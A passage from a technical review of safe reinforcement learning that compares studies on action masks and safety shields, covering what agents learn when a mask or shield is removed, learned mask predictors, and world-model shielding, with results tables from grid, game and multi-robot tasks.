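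The unknown substitute may be responsible for part of the collapse. Craftax subtracts 0.1 for each lost health point, and a player starts with nine, so an agent that dies without earning any achievement has a return of −0.9. An achievement is worth at least 1, so an average of −0.9 means that the agents earned at most about one in every 20 episodes. That is surprisingly poor for agents that had only lost their masks, because training had adjusted their logits for valid actions, and in μRTS such agents kept more than 40 percent of their return.

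The high probability of "descend" in the wrong states is better evidence that these policies depended on the mask, because it doesn't rely on the substitute. The high feature correlation in masked agents also supports this, because it suggests that the network had learned little about where "descend" is valid. To fix this, Zabounidis and colleagues train a classifier alongside the policy and use its predictions as the mask.

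### Switching a shield off suddenly or gradually

Carr and colleagues removed the shield and let their agents keep learning. In one version, REINFORCE agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes before the researchers removed it all at once. In the other, the researchers gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0. They used the same six grid tasks as before.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
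|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues define these counts only briefly, as violations during and after learning across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. This seems to mean that each column covers 5,000 episodes, with "after" referring to a separate set run once training has ended. If so, and since an episode can contain at most one violation, 20 percent of episodes ended in a violation for agents that never had a shield, 10 percent for agents whose shield was switched off suddenly, and 0.1 percent for agents whose shield was switched off gradually. They do not report how the violations were spread over the tasks, so the average of 502 after a sudden switch-off could come mostly from one or two of them.

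The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 training episodes. After it was suddenly switched off, the agents committed 1,867 violations in the remaining 4,000 episodes, or in 47 percent of them. They also kept earning more reward than agents that never had a shield, which Carr and colleagues attribute to the shielded agents having already found the rare rewards. The agents still committed violations on the way to the goal, even though they knew how to reach it.

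Gradual withdrawal has a larger advantage than the earlier two-action calculation would predict. Suppose the shield is on with probability p at each step and the policy would otherwise take the forbidden action with probability q. Violations then occur at a rate of (1 − p)q, but the agent learns about the forbidden action only when the shield is off, so learning also slows by a factor of 1 − p. With the settings used earlier, bringing q down to 1 percent still takes about 279 violations, spread over more steps.

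Carr and colleagues' agents could learn from far fewer failures than the sudden switch-off caused, possibly because of how REINFORCE assigns credit. When an episode goes worse than expected, REINFORCE lowers the probability of the actions that led up to the failure, including useful ones. After a sudden switch-off, many episodes fail at once, so the agent may unlearn good behaviour along with bad. Under gradual withdrawal, most episodes still succeed, so an occasional failure does less damage.

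The speed of the withdrawal also matters, because a shield that is still on most of the time prevents violations whatever the agent has learned. Carr and colleagues don't give a figure for how quickly p fell, so the 5 violations after learning are better evidence of what the agent learned than the 27 during learning, provided the shield was completely off by then.

The agents may also have had unusually good information. Those in this experiment's reward curves received the set of states they might be in, which the shield uses to decide which actions to block. They still received this input after the researchers removed the shield. An agent that sees only raw observations would find it harder to imitate the shield.

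Gradual withdrawal can teach an agent to avoid harm only by letting some harm occur. The reward also has to discourage violations. Three of the six tasks had penalties of 1,000 for failure, while in the refuelling task an agent that crashed or ran out of battery only lost its chance of a reward of 10. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield where violations are "unfortunate but not safety-critical". For a robot that can injure people, one violation in 1,000 episodes may be too many.

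### Penalties for blocked proposals

Another remedy is to penalise the agent during training for proposing actions that the shield blocks. Suppose the shield always replaces an unsafe action u with a safe action a and subtracts c from the reward. Proposing u is then worth c less than proposing a. With an entropy coefficient β, the agent learns to propose u only e^(−c/β) times as often as a. For β = 0.01, it proposes u 0.7 percent as often as a if the penalty is 0.05, and 0.005 percent as often if the penalty is 0.1.

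This penalty can be small because the shield prevents the agent from ever receiving the gain from the unsafe action, so the penalty doesn't have to outweigh it. For the same reason, the agent's aversion may not last. If the designer removes both the shield and the penalty and continues training, the agent can receive that gain for the first time and learn to take an unsafe shortcut worth 0.3 more than the safe route.

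When actions are continuous, projection turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. In the earlier work it reviews, agents penalized in proportion to the size of the correction often did better than agents given a constant penalty or none.

Markgraf and colleagues also analyse a design that makes the correction the last layer of the policy and computes gradients through it. The gradient loses its component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, so training does not push an unsafe proposal back towards the boundary. Action aliasing did more harm in this design than when the correction was part of the environment, but with an added penalty it could match or beat the other design. Both designs assume that the safeguard stays in place during deployment.

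### Snake with penalties for blocked actions

Könighofer and colleagues tested whether such penalties make it safe to remove the shield. Their agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or make the other snake crash. The agents used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action. At every crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision for each corridor.

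In the main comparison, the reward encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. The agent received a reward of 100 for winning and a penalty of 100 for losing. With some shields, it also received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, whether or not it had proposed that action. The strict shields blocked actions with a risk above 1 percent, and the permissive one blocked those above 50 percent. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

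| Training | Reward without shield | Wins without shield | Reward with shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 | 870 | 96.0 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 39.1 | 698 | 93.3 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalty | 60.3 | 776 | 97.5 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, with penalty | 45.1 | 741 | 96.9 | 925 |

With a shield in place, all four agents did about equally well. Without one, the agent that had trained unshielded was clearly the best. It won 43 fewer times without the shield than with it, while the agent that trained with a strict shield and no penalty won 208 fewer times. Adding the penalty reduced that drop by about a third, to 143. Könighofer and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

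A policy-gradient agent learns about a blocked action only when it proposes it, but here every blocked action at a crossing received a penalty each time, whether or not the agent proposed it. A lack of feedback therefore doesn't explain why the penalties failed. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early. The shield penalises a turn that might lead to a collision many steps later, whereas an unshielded agent also experiences the moves that immediately cause one.

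The size of the penalty may also have misled the agent. An action with a 2 percent risk of losing 100 has an expected loss of 2, but the strict shield penalised it by 100, the same as an action with a 90 percent risk. The agent could therefore learn which actions were blocked without learning which of them were worst, which it needs to know when every corridor carries some risk and it has to choose one.

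Könighofer and colleagues also trained a more conservative agent, which earned more for eating apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent. Training with the strict shield and penalties clearly reduced this agent's violations once the shield was off, while training with the permissive shield and penalties did not. The agent trained without a shield still had the fewest violations.

That agent learned by losing many games during training, when all the shielded agents earned more reward. If failures during training do little harm, as in a simulator, the results favour training without a shield when the final policy has to act alone. If failures do serious harm, the designer may prefer to train with a shield and leave it on, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend.

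### Why the results differ

The four studies removed a mask or shield under very different conditions.

| Tasks | Algorithm | Effect of a violation | Feedback on blocked actions | Learning after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μRTS | PPO | Wasted step | None | None |
| Craftax and MiniHack | PPO | Wasted step, sometimes a penalty of 0.01 | None | None |
| Six grid tasks | REINFORCE | End of the episode, often with a large penalty | None while the shield is on | Up to 4,000 episodes |
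| Snake | Deep Q-learning | Usually a lost game | None or a penalty of 100 | None |

Only Carr and colleagues' agents could learn from their own violations after the mask or shield was removed and reached a violation rate near zero. The other three studies measured what agents had learned from restricted training alone. In Snake, feedback on blocked actions helped, but less than experiencing real collisions did.

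How much violations lower the return depends on how much harm each one does. In μRTS, an agent could waste three quarters of its steps and still earn a return of 17. In Snake, one bad turn can lose the game, so even a much lower violation rate can reduce the return substantially.

The algorithms also fail in different ways. A policy-gradient agent that samples its actions spreads some probability over all the actions that the mask used to exclude, so it does worse when there are many of them. A Q-learning agent normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it fails if its estimate for even one of those actions is too high. This can easily happen because the agent has never tried the action and seen the result.

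### Training on states that the filter prevents

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but Gadipudi and colleagues varied the algorithm and the training states separately in one experiment. Three simulated robots, each sensing only what was nearby, had to swap places across an arena with four obstacles. During training, a central filter replaced unsafe commands with the closest safe ones, and none of the researchers' own training runs had a collision. After training, they removed the filter and tested each version in 300 episodes. They also tested the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles, without further training.

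| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |

The collision columns give the percentage of episodes with at least one collision. The SAC robots reached every goal but collided in almost every episode. They had learned to head for their goals and rely on the filter to keep them apart. The policies acted deterministically, so random sampling doesn't explain the collisions.

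SAC trains its policy to choose commands with high estimated values. During training, the filter corrected commands to drive into obstacles before they could do harm, so the estimates for such commands were too high. Implicit Q-learning avoids this by evaluating only the commands that the robots executed, all of which the filter had approved or corrected. The policy then imitates the better ones. This change alone reduced collisions from 98.3 to 8 percent of episodes.

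The remaining collisions have another cause. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy had no practice in them. Gadipudi and colleagues generated such states artificially, with robots close to obstacles, walls or one another and moving towards them. For each state, they took the command of a simple goal-seeking controller, let the filter correct it, and trained the policy to imitate the result. This is the distillation in the table, and it can be done without putting a real robot in danger.

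None of the versions trained with distillation collided in 300 episodes of the three-robot test, though the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. In the 16-robot test, the version trained only with distillation had the fewest collisions, which suggests that the safety came mainly from imitating the filter. Adding reinforcement learning helped more of the robots reach their goals.

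Gadipudi and colleagues also tested CBF-RL, which keeps the filter during training and adds penalties for filter corrections and for getting too close to obstacles or other robots. Their version differed from the plain SAC version only in its reward. A single robot trained with CBF-RL collided in at most 4 percent of episodes and nearly always reached its goal. In the three-robot test, the penalties reduced collisions from 98.3 to 44 percent of episodes, but the share of robots that reached their goals fell from 100 to 11 percent. Every route through a crowded crossing passes close to an obstacle or another robot, so the penalties discourage the robots from crossing at all.

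Distillation also has a mathematical guarantee. Let h be a robot's distance from the edge of its safety margin, negative when the robot is inside the margin. The filter requires h to shrink no faster than αh per second. If the distilled policy never exceeds this limit by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. With α = 2 and ν = 0.1 metres per second, the robot enters the margin by at most 5 centimetres. The errors don't accumulate, because the rule requires a robot inside the margin to move back out.

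The proof covers robots whose velocity the policy sets directly. The robots in the table control their acceleration instead, and for them an additional error term can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests. In 17 of 18 flights with teams of three or five small quadrotors, all the drones reached their goals without contact.

Even for the simpler robots, the training error limits the probability of a collision only if the artificial states cover the situations that the robots later meet. Gadipudi and colleagues trained their policies with three robots. When they tested them with 16, even the version with implicit Q-learning and distillation collided in 7 percent of episodes.

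## Learned predictors of which actions are allowed

If the true mask will not be available after training, the designer can train a network to predict it and use the prediction as the mask. The agent still depends on a filter, but the filter no longer needs the environment's rules. If the rules are available during training, they can supply the training labels, and the predictor can learn without any violations. Otherwise, the predictor has to learn from forbidden actions that the agent takes.

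### Training on the true mask

Zabounidis and colleagues call their version feasibility classification. It adds one yes-or-no output per action to a masked PPO agent.

1. An encoder, the part of the network that all outputs share, turns the state into a feature vector.
2. The policy and value outputs use these features as usual, and the true mask restricts the policy during training.
3. For each action, an extra linear output gives an estimated probability that the action is valid.
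4. A classification loss measures how far these estimates are from the true mask. Training minimises this loss, multiplied by 10, together with the PPO loss.
5. After training, the program allows every action with an estimate above 0.5 and masks the rest.

The true mask labels all 43 Craftax actions in every state the agent visits, so the network learns about forbidden actions that the agent never tries. The classification loss also changes the encoder, because the output for "descend" can't be accurate unless corridors and staircases have different features. In the hybrid network, the correlation between features in states where an action is valid and states where it is invalid fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. It fell more slowly for "descend" and was still between 0.65 and 0.7 early in training.

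Someone still has to write down the rules for when each action is allowed. For Craftax, the researchers coded the preconditions of each action by hand to match the game's source code. They expect the method to be most useful for robots trained in simulation.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the policy

Only 5 to 8 of the 43 actions are valid in a typical Craftax state, so most of the classifier's predictions are easy rejections. Focal loss, a standard remedy for this imbalance, multiplies the usual loss −log p by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.17 at p = 0.5 but only 0.000001 at p = 0.99, so training concentrates on the uncertain cases.

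However, focal loss treats an error on an action the agent never uses like an error on one it relies on. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore weight each action by

w(a) = π(a | s) · |log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s)|,

where π is the policy without a mask, π_true is the policy with the true mask and π_pred is the policy with the predicted mask. They then scale the weights to sum to 1 in each state. To keep the logarithms finite, they give masked actions a logit of −20 here.

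Suppose the unmasked policy gives "attack" a probability of 60 percent and "drink" 1 percent. Both actions are valid, but the classifier forbids them with equal confidence. Focal loss weights the two errors equally, while the new loss weights the error on "attack" at least 60 times as heavily.

The researchers call this the KL-balanced loss because the weights resemble the terms of a KL divergence. In an actual KL divergence between the two masked policies, the first factor would be π_true, which is almost zero for forbidden actions, so forbidden actions that the classifier wrongly allows would add almost nothing to the loss. The published formula uses the unmasked π instead, so these errors still add to the loss.

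### Returns with predicted masks

The table gives average returns for agents trained with each loss, tested with the true mask and with their own predicted mask.

| Environment | Network | Trained without a mask | Focal, true mask | Focal, predicted mask | KL-balanced, true mask | KL-balanced, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax | Simple | 26.9 | 24.6 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Craftax | Recurrent | 36.7 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
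| Craftax | Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.0 | 21.2 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Craftax-Classic | Simple | 19.2 | 19.4 | 15.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| Craftax-Classic | Recurrent | 19.8 | 20.3 | 14.8 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Craftax-Classic | Hybrid | 19.2 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 18.4 |

Agents trained with a mask but no classifier had collapsed to about −0.9 on both games, so training a classifier with either loss is a large improvement. But with focal loss, the hybrid agent's Craftax return fell by more than half when it switched to predicted masks.

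Zabounidis and colleagues report that the hybrid agent loses 2 percent without the true mask, but they compare its score of 43.2 with the 43.9 of an agent trained without a mask. The hybrid agent scores 48.8 with the true mask, so the loss is about 11 percent. An appendix reports a gap of at most 5 percent for the same network and settings, which doesn't match the main results.

The 11 percent is the return lost to prediction errors. The comparison with 43.9 matters to a designer who knows that the final agent will have no true mask, and by that comparison the method does not improve final return. On Craftax, only the simple network did better with a predicted mask than with none, and its returns varied between runs by more than that difference. The researchers acknowledge that predicted masks do not beat unmasked training, and attribute this to the policy having learned under true masks.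 They suggest training a second policy output that uses predicted masks throughout.

The method speeds up training. In a separate comparison, masked agents learned faster, and unmasked agents with a classifier caught up only after about 400 million frames. By the end, both groups' classifiers were 99 percent accurate, and the two groups earned similar returns when using predicted masks. Masking during training therefore did not improve the classifier, because the labels were enough to train it.

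Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the classifier helps when the true mask stays on. The hybrid agent's return rose from 45.6 to 48.8, but the simple and recurrent agents did slightly worse with the KL-balanced classifier than without it.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier can cause a violation by allowing a forbidden action, or make the task impossible by forbidding a valid one. The Craftax returns mainly reflect the second error, because most invalid actions there only waste a step. The researchers did not count violations under predicted masks. The true mask also forbids walking into lava, which kills the player, so the same 0.5 threshold applies to harmless invalid actions and fatal ones.

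An accuracy of 99 percent per action still leaves many masks with an error. If errors are independent, all 43 predictions are correct in about 65 percent of states (0.99⁴³). This falls to 27 percent at an accuracy of 97 percent, which is roughly what the predictor reached when the classification loss had a weight of only 0.1. Each prediction would have to be correct about 99.98 percent of the time to produce a fully correct mask in 99 percent of states. Real errors probably cluster in difficult states, which leaves more masks fully correct, but 99 percent accuracy still means an average of 0.43 errors per state.

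If 6 actions are valid and every action has the same error rate, the classifier wrongly allows an average of 0.37 forbidden actions per state and wrongly forbids 0.06 valid ones. A wrongly allowed action causes a violation only if the agent picks it, but training under a true mask does little to discourage the agent from doing so.

Average accuracy can also hide a serious error on a rare action. Suppose "descend" is valid in one state out of 1,000. A classifier that always forbids it is 99.9 percent accurate on that action, but the agent can never leave the first floor. In Craftax, rejecting every action in every state would be 81 to 88 percent accurate. Errors matter more in states with few valid actions. While the player sleeps, the only valid action is to do nothing, and if the classifier forbids that, the mask allows either no actions or only invalid ones.

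The designer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. If the penalty is h for a violation and b for wrongly forbidding a valid action, the agent should take the risk when the estimated probability of validity exceeds h/(h + b). When h is 99 times b, the threshold is 0.99. This rule requires accurate probabilities, so that nine out of ten actions rated 0.9 are valid, but neither of the two losses guarantees that accuracy.

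### Learning from rejected actions

Even without a rule that labels actions as valid or invalid, an agent may learn that an action was invalid after trying it. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of feedback in Zork, a text game in which the player types commands. If the player tries to climb a tree where there is none, the game replies that this is impossible. Such replies are converted into a yes-or-no elimination signal. An action elimination network learns to predict this signal, and a deep Q-learning agent chooses only among the actions that have not been eliminated.

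Learning the same thing from reward takes far longer because the difference in value is small. The researchers estimate that the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion for γ = 0.99. Seurin and colleagues use a similar signal to lower the estimated values of forbidden actions, whereas the elimination network removes them from the list of available actions.

To avoid removing valid actions, the method subtracts a margin for uncertainty from its predicted signal for an action. It eliminates the action only if the result exceeds a limit, which was 0.6 in the experiments. The margin shrinks as the agent tries the action in similar states. In the simplest case, where all states have the same features, the prediction after k failures is k/(k + 1) and the margin is √(0.5/(k + 1)). The difference first exceeds 0.6 after seven failures.

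If the true signal is a linear function of fixed features, then with high probability the method never eliminates a valid action. It tries each invalid action a finite number of times if the signal has no noise, and otherwise the number of tries grows only logarithmically. A network's features change during training, so the practical version periodically refits the linear model, and these guarantees hold only approximately.

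Keeping an action available until the agent has enough evidence against it suits invalid actions. For unsafe actions, a designer would want to block each action until there is enough evidence that it is safe.

In one quest with 215 actions, the agent did about as well as one given only 35 hand-picked actions. In the full game, where the maximum score is 350, its average best score was 39 with 131 actions and 16 with 1,227. The score may have dropped because the method learns about each action separately. Eliminating 1,200 invalid commands in a single kind of room would take about 8,400 failures by the calculation above.

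*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) treats learning an unknown mask as an exploration problem, where the agent must identify the allowed actions efficiently. It also covers cases where the rules are known but computing the mask takes too long. The paper criticises learning a mask from penalties, because they mix a fixed fact, whether an action is permitted, with a noisy reward. One rejection is enough to show that a fixed rule forbids an action in a given state, while estimating an average reward takes many tries. The paper also discusses transferring a learned mask to another task.

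### Masking actions by their predicted effects

Some environments give no signal when an action is invalid. *Learning State-Specific Action Masks for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) infers which actions are invalid from their predicted effects. The method trains one model to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. In each state, it uses these models to predict the effect of every action, then groups actions with similar effects. It masks any action that is predicted to leave the state unchanged and earn no reward, and keeps one action from each remaining group. A mask network then learns to reproduce these choices. *No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) also filters out redundant actions without prior knowledge, by comparing the distributions of states that the actions lead to.

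In μRTS, PPO agents with the learned mask reached a return of 35, compared with 30 without a mask and 40 with the true mask. By the end of training, the learned mask covered only about 45 percent of the invalid actions. Wang and colleagues trained the mask first and then used it to train a new agent, so the comparison appears to leave out the experience used to learn the mask.

The models need examples of actions that do nothing, so the agent has to take those forbidden actions first. If the mask wrongly blocks a useful action, the agent stops collecting data about it, and the mistake can persist. The method would also block waiting, even where waiting is the right choice. It can't identify unsafe actions, because these usually change the state. In the conveyor example, riding from B2 to B3 looks like ordinary movement.

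### Blocking each catastrophe after it happens once

ShieldPPO, the algorithm in Shperberg, Liu and Stone's *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), records every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and masks that action whenever the agent returns to that state. The table starts empty and, unlike a predictor with features shared across states, doesn't generalize to similar states. The agent therefore has to make each catastrophic mistake once before it is blocked. For 1,000 hazardous states with one unsafe action each, that could mean 1,000 violations.

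If a network replaced the table of recorded mistakes, it could generalise, but it could also block safe actions or allow a recorded mistake to happen again. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using both, with the table preventing repeats and the network covering new cases.

The table works only if states recur exactly and the catastrophes fit in memory. The hardest requirement is that the agent must also learn which action was to blame. For the warehouse robot, the table would have to record the ride from B2, not the last move into the shredder. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the environment supplies this label, and suggest that it could come from a simulator run backwards or from human accident investigators.

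The experiments used a grid where tiles occasionally turned to lava. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava. ShieldPPO was the only algorithm that consistently found the best policy. Ordinary PPO and a risk-averse version of SAC mostly learned not to move, which is why the SAC version made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO. Ten agents sharing one table learned about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

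The agents could not see the lava and received only a code for the current arrangement of lava tiles. The researchers chose this code to prevent generalisation from one hazard to another. This favours a lookup table over a neural network, but a network might do better where dangerous states look alike.

### Shielding with a learned world model

A learned shield can also predict violations several steps ahead. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), He, León and Belardinelli built one for Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains partly on imagined experience. They call the method latent shielding because the model predicts a compressed internal ("latent") state instead of the full observation. An extra output of the model predicts whether each imagined state is a violation.

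Before each action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 possible futures, each two to six steps long. If the share of futures containing a violation exceeds a threshold, the shield checks the other actions until it finds one that seems safe. If none does, it picks an action at random. The agent also receives a penalty for each override. Unlike a shield computed from a correct model, this one does not guarantee safety, and the agent must visit unsafe states before the model can recognise them.

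An untrained model might label every state unsafe, so the shield would interfere constantly and the agent might never collect the experience needed to correct the model. He and colleagues therefore use a shield introduction schedule. In their grid task, the shield is off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, in every second one from episode 20, and in all of them after episode 30. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule earned more reward than agents whose learned shield was on from the beginning. Carr and colleagues instead started with the shield on and gradually switched it off, because their shield was correct from the start.

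The table compares the learned shield with no shield and with a shield that uses the simulator itself to look ahead. In the grid tasks, the agent had to reach targets while avoiding red squares. In the driving task, it had to stop near a cliff edge using controls that sometimes stuck. All shields stayed on during testing.

| Task | Training violations: none / learned / simulator | Test violations per episode: none / learned / simulator |
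|---|---|---|
| Grid, same layout | 2,306 / 1,262 / 0 | 2.25 / 0.30 / 0 |
| Grid, varying layouts | 15,309 / 14,018 / 0 | 33.7 / 4.5 / 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 / 58 / 24 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 / 92 / 80 | 0.54 / 0.18 / 0.22 |

The learned shield reduced test violations by about 87 percent on both grid tasks. When layouts varied, however, it reduced training violations by only 8 percent, less than the variation between runs. The simulator-based shield prevented every violation on the grids, but the world model of the agent using it made poorer predictions in the example He and colleagues examined. They suggest the model represented unsafe states poorly because the agent had never entered one.
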